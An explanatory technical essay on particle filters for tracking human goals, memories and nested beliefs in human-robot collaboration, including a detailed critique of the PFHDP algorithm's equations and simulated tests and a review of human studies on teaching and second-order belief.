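A robot that infers a person's goal from a fixed list already implements part of a particle filter. Each goal is a particle weighted by the robot's belief in it, and Bayes' rule updates the weights after every action. Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* that such a robot never considers new goals because it lacks a prediction step, so they add one to their robot.

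In one system, a person steers a robot arm with a joystick to do household tasks, and the robot tries to help. A large language model reads a description of the scene and proposes goals such as opening the oven. The robot queries the model several times in parallel and groups proposals that mean the same thing. It stops querying when at most 5% of the proposals have come up only once, and discards those one-off proposals. The remaining goals become the particles, and goals that came up more often start with more weight. If the person opens the oven, the next set of goals might include putting food in it.

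The weights then change with the person's joystick movements:

P(a_H | s, θ) ∝ exp(β (cos(a_H, a_R) + 1))

Here a_R is the movement the robot would make if the goal were θ. The cosine is 1 if the person pushes in the same direction, 0 at a right angle and −1 in the opposite direction. This is the Boltzmann rule with the cosine in place of the Q-value. With β = 2 (an invented value), a push straight towards the oven and at a right angle to the direction of the sponge favours the oven by about 7.4 to 1.

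To guard against mistakes, Fu and colleagues also cap each goal's weight at 0.95, so the robot never becomes certain. It helps only when one goal's weight exceeds 0.8, and then contributes a tenth of the movement. If the person's push has a negative cosine with every goal's movement, the robot doesn't help, since the true goal may be missing from its list. A kitchen robot that worked this way could add bruschetta to its candidates partway through a meal, unlike a robot with a fixed Θ.

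Twelve people tried the system. On tasks the robot already had suitable skills for, they succeeded more often and finished sooner than with two earlier assistance methods. On unfamiliar tasks, they always succeeded by their third attempt, after the robot had learned from the first two. With one of the earlier methods, people succeeded about 67% of the time, but they did not get three attempts. People who steered the arm without help were about as fast and successful as those using the new system, so its main benefit was reducing time on the joystick. Eleven of the twelve preferred the new system.

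This robot doesn't model what people think it knows. If someone pushes the joystick harder towards the oven because the robot seems not to have understood, the filter treats the push like any other.

### When particles are faulty memories

Someone can also choose badly because she has forgotten something. A cook who reopens the fridge to check for spinach may seem to be making random mistakes when she doesn't remember what she saw. Zhu and colleagues use particles to track what such a person remembers and how fast her memory decays.

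In one simulation, a person in a T-shaped maze has to look at an object in a room at the bottom, remember it, and then walk to the arm of the T that has the same object. At every time step, each sighting in her memory disappears with a fixed probability, called the decay rate. At a rate of 0.4, a single sighting survives three steps with a probability of 0.6³, or 0.22. The simulated person acts sensibly given what she remembers, and has learned to allow for her forgetting. At a rate of 0, she looks once and walks to the correct arm. At 0.4, she looks at the object for longer, and at 0.7 she goes back to check. At 1, she guesses without looking.

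The observer doesn't know her decay rate or what she currently remembers, so the filter has two layers. Each outer particle is a guess at the decay rate, and it has its own set of inner particles, which are guesses at her current memory. At every step, the filter:

- makes each inner memory decay at random, at the rate its outer particle specifies;
- works out what someone with that memory would believe about the maze;
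- multiplies the inner particle's weight by the probability that someone with that belief would act as she did;
- adds up the inner weights to update the weight of the decay rate.

If she turns back to check the object, the filter gives more weight to rates near 0.7 and less to a rate of 0. An exact calculation would have to consider every way her memories could have decayed. With |S| states and t steps, the computation required grows as |S|ᵗ × t!, while for the filter it grows only in proportion to t and the number of particles.

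In tests with rates from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, the average error in the estimated rate fell by 90% within 45 steps and ended below 0.01. For a while the filter could not distinguish a rate of 0.4 from one of 0.6, because people with those rates often behave alike. Zhu and colleagues then built an assistant that uses the filter. It learned to leave people with good memories alone and to give moderately forgetful people more hints, including reminders of what they had seen. It also learned to tell very forgetful people directly what to do, since they would soon forget a reminder too.

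The simulated people forgot in exactly the way the filter assumed, so the tests can't show how well it would work with real people. But the filter's design keeps it from losing guesses. The random forgetting keeps producing new inner particles, and the filter updates the weights of the decay rates without resampling them, so it never drops a rate.

### Beliefs about another agent's beliefs

PFHDP needs a filter for what one agent thinks another agent believes. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz had already built one for a framework called the interactive POMDP, or I-POMDP. An I-POMDP adds a model of the other agent to the hidden state:

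IS = S × M

IS is the set of interactive states, S is the set of physical states, and M is the set of possible models of the other agent. A model includes that agent's belief, its rewards, and what it can see and do. The two agents may have different goals, or even be opponents.

The other agent may in turn have beliefs about the first, so the framework numbers the levels. At level 0, an agent has beliefs only about the physical world, and treats the other's actions as noise. At level 1, it also has beliefs about the other's level-0 belief, and at level 2 about the other's level-1 belief. Stopping at a fixed level cuts off the infinite hierarchy of beliefs. In the kitchen, the robot's belief about the recipe is roughly at level 0 and the woman's estimate of it at level 1. (The match is only rough because the robot learns from her actions and doesn't treat them as noise.)

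A level 1 belief requires a curve, so a level 2 belief requires a distribution over curves. Because a curve can have any shape, no fixed number of parameters can describe them all. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz prove that beliefs nested this deeply, in their general form, don't assign a probability to some possibilities. Researchers therefore have to restrict the curves or approximate.

The interactive particle filter is an approximation in which every particle includes a guess about the other agent's belief. In the worked example, two agents play the tiger game, and each hears its own growls. Agent i starts with two particles, one for each position of the tiger, and in both, agent j is undecided. An undecided agent listens, but agent i doesn't know what agent j will hear, so each particle splits in two. In one copy, agent j hears a growl from the left and its belief that the tiger is on the left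 rises to 0.85, while in the other it hears a growl from the right and that belief falls to 0.15.

Agent i then hears a growl from the left, and no creaking door to suggest that agent j has opened one. It weights each particle by the probability of what both agents heard:

| Tiger | j's belief in "left" | Probability of what j heard | Probability of what i heard | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
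| Left | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.765 | 0.72 |
| Left | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.765 | 0.13 |
| Right | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.135 | 0.02 |
| Right | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.135 | 0.13 |

Agent i now assigns a probability of 0.85 to the tiger being on the left, and about 0.75 to agent j thinking so too. The filter then resamples to the original number of particles, which would otherwise double every turn.

At deeper levels, the belief inside each particle is itself a set of particles, and the filter has to run again on each of those sets. The table compares how long one belief update took with the particle filter and with a grid-based method, in the tiger game on an old desktop computer.

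| Level | Particles or grid points | Interactive particle filter | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 0.15 s | 22 s |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.33 s | 1 min 25 s |
| 2 | 500 | 2 min 23 s | 34 min 40 s |
| 2 | 1,000 | 11 min 41 s | 77 min 3 s |

With 500 particles, going from level 1 to level 2 made the filter nearly a thousand times slower. With N particles at each level, the number of models of the other agent that the filter has to solve grows as N to the power of the level, in this case from 500 to 250,000. Level 2 also needed many more particles to reach the same accuracy. In a larger game, where a drone searches nine sectors for a moving target, a level-2 update with only 100 particles took almost three minutes, and the grid method could not run.

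Chen and Vasal (2020), in *Multi-Agent Decentralized Belief Propagation on Graphs*, study I-POMDPs in which neighbouring agents exchange messages. They observe that an agent that receives the other's belief as a message doesn't have to maintain nested guesses about it. A kitchen robot could share its belief by showing "soup 20%" on a screen, if the woman understood the number and kept looking at it.

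### The robot's belief as she sees it

PFHDP's filter handles a much easier case than the general I-POMDP, because both partners see every state and action and the model nests beliefs no deeper than the woman's estimate of b_R. Each particle is a list of probabilities, one per recipe, so a turn takes about a hundred ordinary belief updates.

The filter represents the woman's reasoning about the robot. If she sees it reach for the blender, she can conclude that it probably expects soup. Let h_t be everything both partners have seen up to turn t. Li and colleagues write the distribution she needs as

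P(b_R,t | h_t) = η π_R(a_R,t | s_t, b_R,t) ∫ P(b_R,t | b_R,t−1, a_H,t−1) P(b_R,t−1 | h_t−1) db_R,t−1

The integral moves her previous distribution over b_R forward to account for her last action. The term π_R is the probability that a robot with a given belief would do what the robot just did, and η rescales the result.

The filter approximates this with 100 beliefs drawn from a starting distribution. For each one, it calculates what the robot would believe now if it had held that belief a turn ago and then seen the woman's action. It multiplies the particle's weight by the probability that a robot with the updated belief, b̃⁽ⁱ⁾, would take the action she observed:

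w⁽ⁱ⁾ = π_R(a_R | s, b̃⁽ⁱ⁾) × previous weight

Systematic resampling then produces 100 equally weighted particles.

The last step turns these particles into b_H(b_R). In PFHDP, this estimate is a single list of probabilities, as if she had one best guess at what the robot believes. The paper updates it with two formulas:

b′_H(θ) ∝ P(a_R | s, π_R) b_H(θ)

P(a_R | s, π_R) = Σ P(a_R | s, b_R, π_R) P(b_R | h_t)

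The second formula averages the probability of the robot's action over the particles. The first multiplies her old estimate by that average and rescales the result.

### Four particles in the kitchen

Suppose the woman doesn't know what the robot believed at the start, and four particles represent her guesses that its belief in soup was 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. She waits. In the earlier example with β = 2, a wait was 2.39 times as likely if she wanted soup as if she wanted salad. In PFHDP this ratio would depend on the belief in each particle, but keeping it at 2.39 for all of them makes the steps easier to follow. Suppose the robot purées the tomatoes only if its belief in soup is above 0.5, and otherwise does nothing.

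| Starting belief in soup | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief after she waits | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Weight if the robot purées | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Weight if it does nothing | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The human learns about the robot's belief by watching what it does. If it purées, she can rule out the lowest particle, and her estimate is the average of the others, 0.69. If it does nothing, only the lowest particle survives, and her estimate is 0.21.

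With so few particles, resampling adds its own error. After the robot purées, three particles have to fill four places, so one of them appears twice. The average then becomes 0.64, 0.69 or 0.73, depending on the random number.

### Gaps in the printed equations

The following points come from reading Li and colleagues' published equations, and their code may handle some of these cases differently.

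The prediction step is deterministic, although the paper describes it as drawing each new belief from a distribution. The robot updates its belief by Bayes' rule, so its starting belief and the history determine its current belief. The woman can therefore be unsure only about the starting belief, and each particle is in effect a guess at it. In the original CIRL game, both players know the starting belief, P₀, so she would not need a filter.

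Since the starting belief never changes, the filter loses guesses in resampling and nothing replaces them. *Technical Report* (2019), on methods for nuclear medicine, notes that when the prediction step has little randomness, all the particles can collapse into one within a few steps. Li and colleagues chose systematic resampling to keep the range of beliefs well covered, but it can only copy existing particles. The interactive particle filter gets new guesses from growls that only the other agent hears, and the memory filter gets them from random forgetting. Adding a little noise to each particle would give PFHDP new guesses too. It would also make the modelled woman more realistic, since a person who tries to follow a robot's belief will make small errors every turn.

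The particles also move closer together even without reweighting, because they are all updated on the same evidence. After six waits in a row, the four particles would all be between 0.95 and 1, even if the woman had ignored everything the robot did. So a simulation in which her estimate gets closer to the robot's belief doesn't by itself show that the filter is working.

The robot's policy causes another problem. In PFHDP, the robot always takes the action with the highest expected value. Unless two actions tie, a robot with a given belief takes a given action with probability 1 or 0, so each particle either keeps its weight or loses all of it. One observation can then remove guesses that were almost right.

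Suppose the robot's belief really starts at 0.20, as in the earlier examples. After the woman waits, its belief is 0.37, so it does nothing, and only the particle at 0.21 survives. She waits again. The robot's belief rises to 0.59 and it purées the tomatoes. The surviving particle has reached only 0.39, at which the robot should never purée, so its weight becomes 0 too. No particles are left to resample, and the printed algorithm has no rule for this case. This would usually take longer with 100 particles, but they would be spread very thinly over the possible beliefs about ten recipes, the number in the largest kitchen that Li and colleagues test.

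A less rigid model of the robot would avoid this. If the woman allowed a 5% chance that the robot does the opposite of what she expects, then after it does nothing, the particle at 0.21 would have 86% of the weight and the others would share the rest. Her estimate would be 0.27, and the filter could still shift weight to the other particles when the robot purées, as long as the filter had not yet resampled.

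A more basic fault of the formula that updates b_H(b_R) is that it leaves the estimate unchanged whatever the robot does. It multiplies the probabilities of soup and salad by the same number, the overall probability of the robot's action. For example, before the woman waits, the four particles give an average belief in soup of 0.40. Suppose that is her estimate, and the robot then purées, which three of the four particles predict. The formula multiplies 0.40 and 0.60 by 0.75, giving 0.30 and 0.45, and rescaling turns these back into 0.40 and 0.60.

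The robot doesn't know the recipe, so its action depends only on its belief. The paper's first version of the action probability depends on the recipe, and its substitute correctly leaves the recipe out. But the formula doesn't work without that dependence, so the woman's estimate has to come from the particles themselves. Averaging them is the obvious choice, and the example reached 0.69 and 0.21 that way. Li and colleagues list the equation for the distribution over b_R among those they use to compute her estimate, so their program may do something similar.

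Averaging the particles still discards information about how unsure she is. After she waits and before the robot acts, the four particles average 0.57. If she relied only on this average, she would be certain that the robot was about to purée the tomatoes, even though one of the four particles predicts that it will do nothing.

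## The combined algorithm and its simulated tests

PFHDP combines the particle filter, the choice model, the belief updates and the planning in a single loop. Li and colleagues divide the loop into two modules. The forward module covers how the robot chooses its actions and updates b_R, its belief about the recipe. The inverse teaching module covers how the woman chooses her actions and updates b_H(b_R), her estimate of the robot's belief.

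### One cycle in the kitchen

Take the four particles from the last example, at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and a robot that purées only if its belief in soup is above 0.5. The robot's belief is 0.20 and β is 2. The woman wants soup and starts with an estimate of 0.40. One cycle then goes like this:

1. The robot does nothing, because its belief is too low for it to purée.
2. The woman sees this before she acts. She chooses by the Boltzmann rule, using Q-values that depend on her estimate of 0.40, and she waits.
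3. Both partners collect the reward, here 0, and the kitchen moves to its next state.
4. The filter moves each particle forward for her previous action, weights it by the robot's latest action, and resamples. She has no previous action yet, so the particles stay where they are. A robot at 0.7 would have puréed, so that particle drops out.
5. The robot updates its own belief after her wait, from 0.20 to 0.37.
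6. The woman updates her estimate. If she averages the three surviving particles, it is now 0.30.

According to the printed equations, her wait moves the particles only on the next turn, to 0.21, 0.51 and 0.70, so her estimate is always one clue behind. After the last cycle, the robot plans as if the most probable recipe were certain to be her true preference.

The listed steps do not include computing the Q-values that both partners need. The paper gives the Bellman equation for them but no method for solving it. Fisac and colleagues used a belief grid for two recipes. The same kind of grid, at steps of 0.01, would need about 4.3 trillion points for the ten recipes in the largest kitchen that Li and colleagues test, so their program must use an approximation that the paper does not describe.

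### The robot ignores the particles

To choose well, the robot has to predict how the woman will respond, and her response depends on b_H(b_R), which the robot doesn't know. Li and colleagues use b_R instead, both when the robot chooses its action and when it interprets hers. They argue that this substitution will make no difference once the algorithm has converged, because the two beliefs will then be equal. Until then, the robot assumes that she knows its belief exactly, which is the assumption they set out to remove.

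So only the simulated woman uses the particles. If a real person took her place, the filter would go unused, and the robot would be essentially the pragmatic robot of 2017.

One difference from 2017 looks like a misprint. The robot of Fisac and colleagues picks the action a_R that maximises

Σ Q(s, b_R, a_H, a_R; θ) P(a_H | s, b_R, a_R, θ) b_R(θ)

where the sum runs over her possible actions and recipes. Li and colleagues leave out the last factor, b_R(θ), which weights each recipe by its probability. Suppose the robot has the last move of the meal and gives soup a probability of 0.97. With the factor, puréeing is worth 0.97 and adding spinach 0.03. Without it, both are worth 1, and the robot has no reason to prefer either.

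If the robot's last action doesn't depend on its belief, the woman gains nothing by changing that belief one turn earlier, and the same argument applies to every earlier turn. A robot that followed the printed rule would ignore what it had learned throughout the run. Every particle would also predict the same action, so the filter would learn nothing. The program behind the published results probably includes the factor.

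### Agreeing about the belief, and being right

Belief alignment means that the woman correctly estimates what the robot believes about her preferences, while value alignment means that the robot's belief is right. Suppose she wants soup, the robot gives salad a probability of 0.8, and she estimates that probability correctly. Their beliefs are aligned, but the robot is still likely to make the wrong dish. Li and colleagues therefore describe belief alignment as necessary but not sufficient for value alignment.

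The robot also needs evidence that separates the recipes. In logarithms, Bayes' rule becomes a running total:

log odds of θ̂ over θ now = log odds at the start + Σ log [P(a_H | θ̂) / P(a_H | θ)]

Each term in the sum is the evidence from one action. The robot's belief in the true recipe approaches 1 only if the sum grows without limit for every wrong θ, which is the condition Li and colleagues state. With β = 2, a wait was 2.39 times as likely for soup as for salad, so it adds 0.87. Seven waits in a row would raise the robot's belief in soup from 0.20 to 0.99. Slicing bread, which both recipes need equally, adds nothing however often she does it. The sum also stays limited if the evidence from each action shrinks too quickly. If the first action added 0.87 and each later one added half as much as the one before, the sum would never exceed 1.74, and the robot's belief would level off at 0.59.

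A further condition is that, on average, the actions the robot would take for the true recipe fit her behaviour better than those it would take for any other recipe.

Calling belief alignment "necessary" is too strong as a general claim. A literal human has no estimate of the robot's belief, yet a robot can learn what she wants from her ordinary choices. If the robot is 99% sure she wants soup and she thinks it is undecided, she may waste a turn giving a clue, but she will still get her soup. Belief alignment is required only because the robot substitutes b_R for b_H(b_R).

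### ChefWorld and GridWorld

Li and colleagues tested PFHDP in two simulated environments. Their ChefWorld differs from the 2017 kitchen and has N recipes, M types of ingredient and room for five raw items. On each turn, both partners choose an ingredient, and they earn a reward of 1 if the selection matches the human's dish. The total reward counts finished dishes, so one run can cover many meals.

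In GridWorld, both partners move around a square grid, one cell at a time. Certain cells, called feature points, are worth +1 or −1 depending on the human's preferences, and the reward elsewhere depends on the distances to them. The researchers measured the error in the robot's belief as the average distance from each candidate set of preferences to the true one, weighted by the probability the robot gave each candidate. Suppose there are two feature points, and the robot gives a probability of 0.2 to a candidate with the wrong sign for one of them and 0.8 to the truth. The wrong candidate is at a distance of 2 from the truth, so the error is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4.

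In the main tests, γ was 0.9, β was 1, the filter had 100 particles, and each run lasted 200 steps. The results are means of ten runs. The table ranks the four algorithms in ChefWorld by the robot's belief in the true recipe.

| Rank | Algorithm | How it treats the human |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | PFHDP | Makes mistakes, and estimates the robot's belief |
| 2 | ECIRL-R | Makes mistakes, with no estimate of the robot's belief |
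| 3 | oDec-AIRL | No explicit model; learns from how several agents behave together |
| 4 | ECIRL | Perfectly rational |

PFHDP also earned the most reward in the two larger kitchens, which had eight recipes with five ingredients and ten recipes with six. In GridWorld, PFHDP again came first and ECIRL did worst, though beliefs fluctuated much more. Rewards fell slightly for all four algorithms as the grid grew.

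Li and colleagues plot these results but don't give the values, intervals or significance tests in the text. The size of PFHDP's lead is therefore hard to judge, especially with only ten runs. For example, a mean belief of 0.9 could come from ten robots that were each 90% sure of the right recipe, or from nine that were certain of it and one that was certain of the wrong recipe.

The name ECIRL is also misleading. It refers to the 2018 method of Malik and colleagues, whose update already allowed for human mistakes, as Li and colleagues acknowledge in their review of earlier work. But Li and colleagues use the name for a restricted version that assumes the human makes no mistakes, which was bound to struggle here. ECIRL-R is closer to the full 2018 method, so PFHDP's lead over ECIRL-R matters most.

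### What could have produced the lead

Li and colleagues attribute the lead to the woman's estimate of the robot's belief. But in the 2018 model, the woman knows how the robot will respond to each of her actions, so she doesn't need to estimate its belief. A woman who has to infer that belief with a 100-particle filter knows less, and it would be odd if this made her a better partner. The filter should give her an advantage only over a woman who tracks the belief badly or not at all.

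The tests may have made that comparison, because the simulated human was not the same for every algorithm. If an algorithm had a joint value function, which counts the robot's actions as well as the human's, she chose by that function. Otherwise she chose by her own value function, which left the robot out. The paper doesn't say which algorithms had a joint value function. PFHDP clearly does, so its human teaches. If ECIRL-R's human used her own value function, she was a literal human, and the tests compared two kinds of human as well as two kinds of robot.

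The difference between the humans could easily have the larger effect, as it did when Malik and colleagues varied the human and the robot separately. Averaged over the humans, the success rate ranged only from 66% to 77% depending on what the robot expected.

The quality of the planning may also have affected the results. ECIRL plans with tree search, whose output depends on how many games it simulates, and the paper doesn't report that number.

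A test that isolated the filter would keep the robot the same and pair it with three kinds of partner: one who knows the robot's belief, one who tracks that belief with particles, and one who holds a wrong estimate of it and never corrects it. A second test would keep the partner the same and compare a robot that models her estimate with one that uses its own belief in place of her estimate. Li and colleagues report neither test, and they don't compare PFHDP with the 2017 solution it modifies.

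The length of the runs is another reason to doubt that belief alignment explains PFHDP's lead. The main tests used β = 1 and stopped after 200 steps, but in the separate test of β, the two beliefs took about 260 steps to align at that value. The separate test deliberately started the woman's estimate at a random value, and the paper doesn't say where it started in the main tests. If it started equal to the robot's belief, the filter had little to correct. If it started elsewhere, the beliefs had probably not aligned when the runs ended.

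All the simulated humans also made mistakes in the way PFHDP assumes. A real cook might be short-sighted or might not teach as the model expects, and she would not make the same dish for 200 turns. At ten seconds each, 260 turns would take 43 minutes.

### Why might β = 5 beat β = 10?

To test β, Li and colleagues ran ChefWorld for 500 steps. The robot started with equal probabilities for all the recipes, and the woman's estimate of the robot's belief started at random. At β = 0.5, the gap between her estimate and the robot's belief kept oscillating. It closed near step 260 at β = 1, near step 140 at β = 5 and near step 80 at β = 10. But the robot's final belief in the true recipe was higher at β = 5 than at β = 10.

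The printed update never changes the woman's estimate, yet the gap closes, which suggests that the program doesn't use that update. The paper measures the gap by comparing the preference parameters that go with the two beliefs, but it doesn't say how to get a single parameter from a belief. If the parameter is the most likely recipe, the gap would be zero whenever both beliefs put soup first, even if one gives soup a probability of 0.51 and the other 0.99.

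Li and colleagues explain the failure at β = 0.5 by saying that the human acts almost at random, so the robot can't extract useful information. But a low β should only slow the robot's learning, not stop it. If the robot's model of her is right, her choices favour the true recipe on average whenever the two recipes lead her to choose differently. The earlier example with tomatoes, waiting and spinach as the three actions shows how much β matters. The table assumes a literal human who wants soup, the same Q-values throughout, and a robot that knows β and starts with a belief of 0.20.

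| β | Average evidence per choice | Choices needed to reach a belief of 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.034 | about 174 |
| 1 | 0.12 | about 50 |
| 5 | 0.79 | about 8 |
| 10 | 0.93 | about 7 |
| Perfectly rational | 0.69 | about 9 |

Halving β from 1 to 0.5 makes learning about 3.5 times slower here. If belief alignment slowed by the same factor, it would take about 900 steps at β = 0.5 and would not occur within a 500-step run. Alternatively, the robot may be misreading the human's actions, because she chooses them based on what she thinks the robot believes, while the robot interprets them as if she knew what it actually believes.

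They suggest that the other result occurs because a highly rational human is worse at producing pedagogical actions. Nothing in their model has this effect. The woman's Q-values already include whatever she would gain by teaching, so a higher β makes her more likely to teach whenever teaching is best. In the 2017 results of Fisac and colleagues, success kept rising as β increased. In Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's block-building task, a pragmatic robot's belief after one pedagogic action also approaches 1 as β grows.

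The idea is partly true for a literal human. In the table, a perfectly rational woman is less informative than one with β = 10, because she never makes the small mistake of waiting, which would be evidence that she wants soup. But this affects how fast the robot learns, and a difference of one or two choices can't matter after 500 steps.

The woman's wrong starting estimate is a better explanation, since the 2017 model had nothing like it. In the last step of the meal, a woman who wanted salad waited because she was sure the robot already knew. When the robot misreads that wait, it multiplies the odds of soup by 148 if β is 5 and by about 22,000 if β is 10, because a higher β means it assumes she is more rational. But at β = 10 the gap had closed by step 80, which left 420 steps for recovery. Chance is at least as likely an explanation, since a single run out of ten in which the robot settled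 on the wrong recipe would lower the mean belief by about 0.1. Li and colleagues conclude that β has to stay within a certain range, but the test supports only the lower limit.

### How the robot could run the filter itself

The robot can run the filter because it sees the states and both partners' actions and knows its own policy. It could keep its own copy of the woman's particles and use them instead of b_R to predict and interpret her actions.

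*ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (Mirenzi and Admoni, 2026) gives a robot such a copy. Several people take turns teaching the robot a task, such as setting a table. If one of them teaches it where the mug goes while another is away, the absent teacher's idea of what the robot knows becomes out of date. The robot models that idea and updates the model only with the lessons the absent teacher gave and the messages she received. In simulation the copy is exact, because the simulated teachers reason as the robot assumes. With real people, Mirenzi and Admoni have to assume that this is roughly true.

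A robot can also check its assumptions against what the person does. *What Do You Think I Think?* (Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni, 2026) describes a robot learner that keeps several models of the human teacher showing it how to sort cards. The models differ in how strongly biases distort her idea of what the robot has learned. After each card, the robot gives more probability to the models that predicted her choice. In two simulated lessons, it ended up giving the correct model a probability of 0.9 with an unbiased teacher and 0.99 with a biased one. The method uses an I-POMDP to represent the nested beliefs but doesn't solve it for a plan, which avoids the step that takes the most computation.

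The same idea would help in the last step of the meal. Suppose β is 5, the robot's belief in soup is 0.20, and it thinks there is an even chance that the woman wrongly puts that belief at 0.001. If she does, she expects the robot to add spinach whatever she does, so she waits half the time whichever dish she wants. If her estimate is right, she waits 99.3% of the time for soup and 0.7% for salad. She waits. The four products are:

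| What she wants | Her estimate | Starting probability × chance of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Soup | Right | 0.10 × 0.993 = 0.099 |
| Soup | Wrong | 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.050 |
| Salad | Right | 0.40 × 0.007 = 0.003 |
| Salad | Wrong | 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.200 |

After rescaling, the robot's belief in soup is 0.42, and it assigns a probability of 0.71 to her being mistaken about what it believes. PFHDP's robot, which assumes she knows its belief, would raise its belief in soup to 0.97 and purée the tomatoes. But if she did mean the wait as a signal for soup, the more cautious robot has missed it. With only a one in ten chance that she is mistaken, its belief in soup would be 0.81 and it would purée.

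The robot now has to infer from one action both what she wants and what she thinks it knows. *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar problem, in which a robot car repeatedly merges in front of the same driver. The car tracks how defensive the driver thinks it is, on a scale from 0 to 1. This belief affects her driving only through how much she currently cares about progress compared with safety. The filter therefore has two layers, like the one for faulty memories, with outer particles for her belief about the car and inner ones for her current priorities. It reweights the inner particles based on her driving. The outer ones also depend on what she has seen the car do, such as how closely it cut in.

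This filter also avoids the loss of guesses that can occur in PFHDP. On each turn, Mun and colleagues scatter every outer particle slightly, occasionally replace one with a random new guess, and resample only when the effective sample size is low. They draw the new value of a particle at φ from a beta distribution, which keeps it between 0 and 1. The distribution has mean φ, and a number κ sets its spread. With κ = 50 (an invented value), the kitchen particle at 0.21 would typically move by about 0.06. The random new guesses would make a surprising action less likely to eliminate every particle.

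### Limits, code and replies

Li and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm fails if β is too low and that the human has to keep supplying evidence. They plan to add deep networks for larger problems and to extend the method to more than two agents, environments the partners can't fully see, and other forms of communication. They don't mention tests with people.

Li and colleagues' paper appeared in March 2026. Its page in the conference proceedings doesn't link to any code, and no reply, replication or follow-up seems to have appeared by October. Without the code, other researchers can't tell whether the program weights the recipes by their probability, how it computes the Q-values, or which simulated human each baseline worked with.

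## What people think the robot knows

The simulated woman in PFHDP knows which recipes the robot is considering, and she corrects her estimate of its belief by watching what it does. Psychologists have studied how well people track what a human learner believes, and a few roboticists have tested the same thing with robots.

### Confident teachers

Aboody, Velez-Ginorio and colleagues (2018), in *When teaching breaks down*, asked 20 adults to teach a simple rule about a machine. The machine came with five blocks and lit up whenever blocks B and E were both on top of it. The teachers knew that their learners would start out not knowing how it worked. They chose 8.2 examples on average and were confident that a beginner would learn the rule from them (mean rating 6.05 out of 7).

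For each teacher, ten new people then studied the teacher's examples and predicted whether each of the 31 combinations of blocks would light up the machine. Only half of these 200 learners made at most one mistake. When asked to explain the machine, 42 learners knew that it needed some combination of blocks but got the combination wrong. Another 45 had a different kind of theory, such as that the distance between the blocks mattered or that the blocks had to spell an English word.

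The examples were mostly good. Aboody and colleagues gave them to a simulated learner that follows Shafto's model and therefore expects a helpful teacher. When the learner considered 30 rules, each with one block or two blocks joined by "and" or "or", it identified the correct rule from the examples of 15 of the 20 teachers. When it considered 120 rules, including ones like "B and either E or C", it succeeded with only 5 teachers. A simulated learner that treated the examples as random became at least 95% sure of the rule with 13 teachers when it considered 30 rules and with 2 when it considered 120. Expecting a helpful teacher therefore helped the learner a little, but considering fewer rules helped far more.

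In a second study, 200 new learners first saw two other machines that worked by having certain blocks on top. They then studied the same examples as before. This time they predicted 92% of the combinations correctly on average, and 75% of them stated the right rule, compared with 52% in the first study. The number with the wrong kind of theory fell from 45 to 7. (A journal version followed in 2023.)

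The teachers were wrong about which possibilities the learners were considering. Suppose the woman in the kitchen wants soup and thinks the robot is choosing between soup and salad. She leaves the spinach alone, which is a good clue that she doesn't want salad. But if the robot is also considering bruschetta, which has no spinach either, it can't tell from this clue whether she wants soup or bruschetta, and she won't see any need to give another. PFHDP can't represent this mistake, because all its particles use the same list of recipes.

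These teachers got no feedback from their learners. A cook can watch how the robot responds, but feedback doesn't always help. Aboody and colleagues describe a 2004 study by Michelene Chi and others in which college students tutored 13- and 14-year-olds about the circulatory system for up to two hours. The tutors could ask as many questions as they liked but still tended to overestimate how much their students knew.

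People do better in simpler lessons. Chen, Palacci and colleagues (2024) ran two online experiments with 312 adults for *A hierarchical Bayesian model of adaptive teaching*. They found that teachers took the learner's background knowledge into account and changed their examples in response to feedback. Learners gave more feedback when a teacher's examples didn't match what they already knew. This suggests that a robot should give feedback when a person's clue makes sense only if that person has misjudged what the robot believes.

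Even teachers who think about the learner don't follow the pedagogic model exactly. Ham and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples*, had people teach short patterns of 0s and 1s by combining them in a longer string. A model of teachers who reason about the learner's beliefs predicted people's choices better than a model of teachers who just prefer simple strings. But people's strings were still simpler than the first model predicted, and adding a penalty for complexity didn't fully close the gap. Because people depart from the model in a consistent direction, a robot can't treat the difference as random noise.

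### Can people tell what a robot believes by watching it?

Yuan, Gao and colleagues (*In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment*, 2022) measured both the robots' estimate of what a person wants and the person's estimate of that estimate. In their game, a person commands three robot scouts that have to cross a map of 400 squares. Along the way, the scouts can save time, investigate suspicious devices, explore, or collect resources. The person knows how important each of these four goals is, as percentages that add up to 100, and the scouts have to work out those percentages. On every round, each scout proposes a move and the person accepts or rejects it.

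The scouts interpret these answers pragmatically, assuming that a person tends to accept proposals that fit her values and that she chooses the answers that will move the scouts' estimate closest to the truth. Occasionally she also sets four sliders to the percentages she thinks the scouts currently believe. The scouts never see these settings, so the sliders measure her second-order belief without affecting the game.

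Yuan and colleagues divided 135 people into three groups of 45. The scouts learned and planned the same way for all three groups, and only the explanations differed. The table gives the rank correlation between the scouts' estimate and the true values, which is 1 if both rank the goals in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

| Group | What came with each proposal | Scouts' estimate compared with true values | Did people get better at judging the scouts' estimate? |
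|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal only | The route | 0.2 | No |
| Brief explanation | The route and its main benefit | 0.4 | Yes |
| Full explanation | Also its costs, and how the scouts' estimate was changing | 0.5 | Yes, and they judged it best |

If there are no ties, a correlation of 0.2 means the scouts ordered 60% of the pairs of goals correctly, and 0.5 means 75%.

PFHDP's filter assumes that a person can learn a robot's belief from its actions alone, and the proposal-only group is the closest thing here to a test of that assumption in humans. These people saw what the scouts proposed and did throughout the game, but were no better at judging the scouts' estimate at the end than at the beginning (p = 0.78). The game was a hard test, with three robots, four goals and an estimate that kept changing. People might do better with one robot and two recipes, though a robot's belief is also easiest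 to guess when there are only two recipes.

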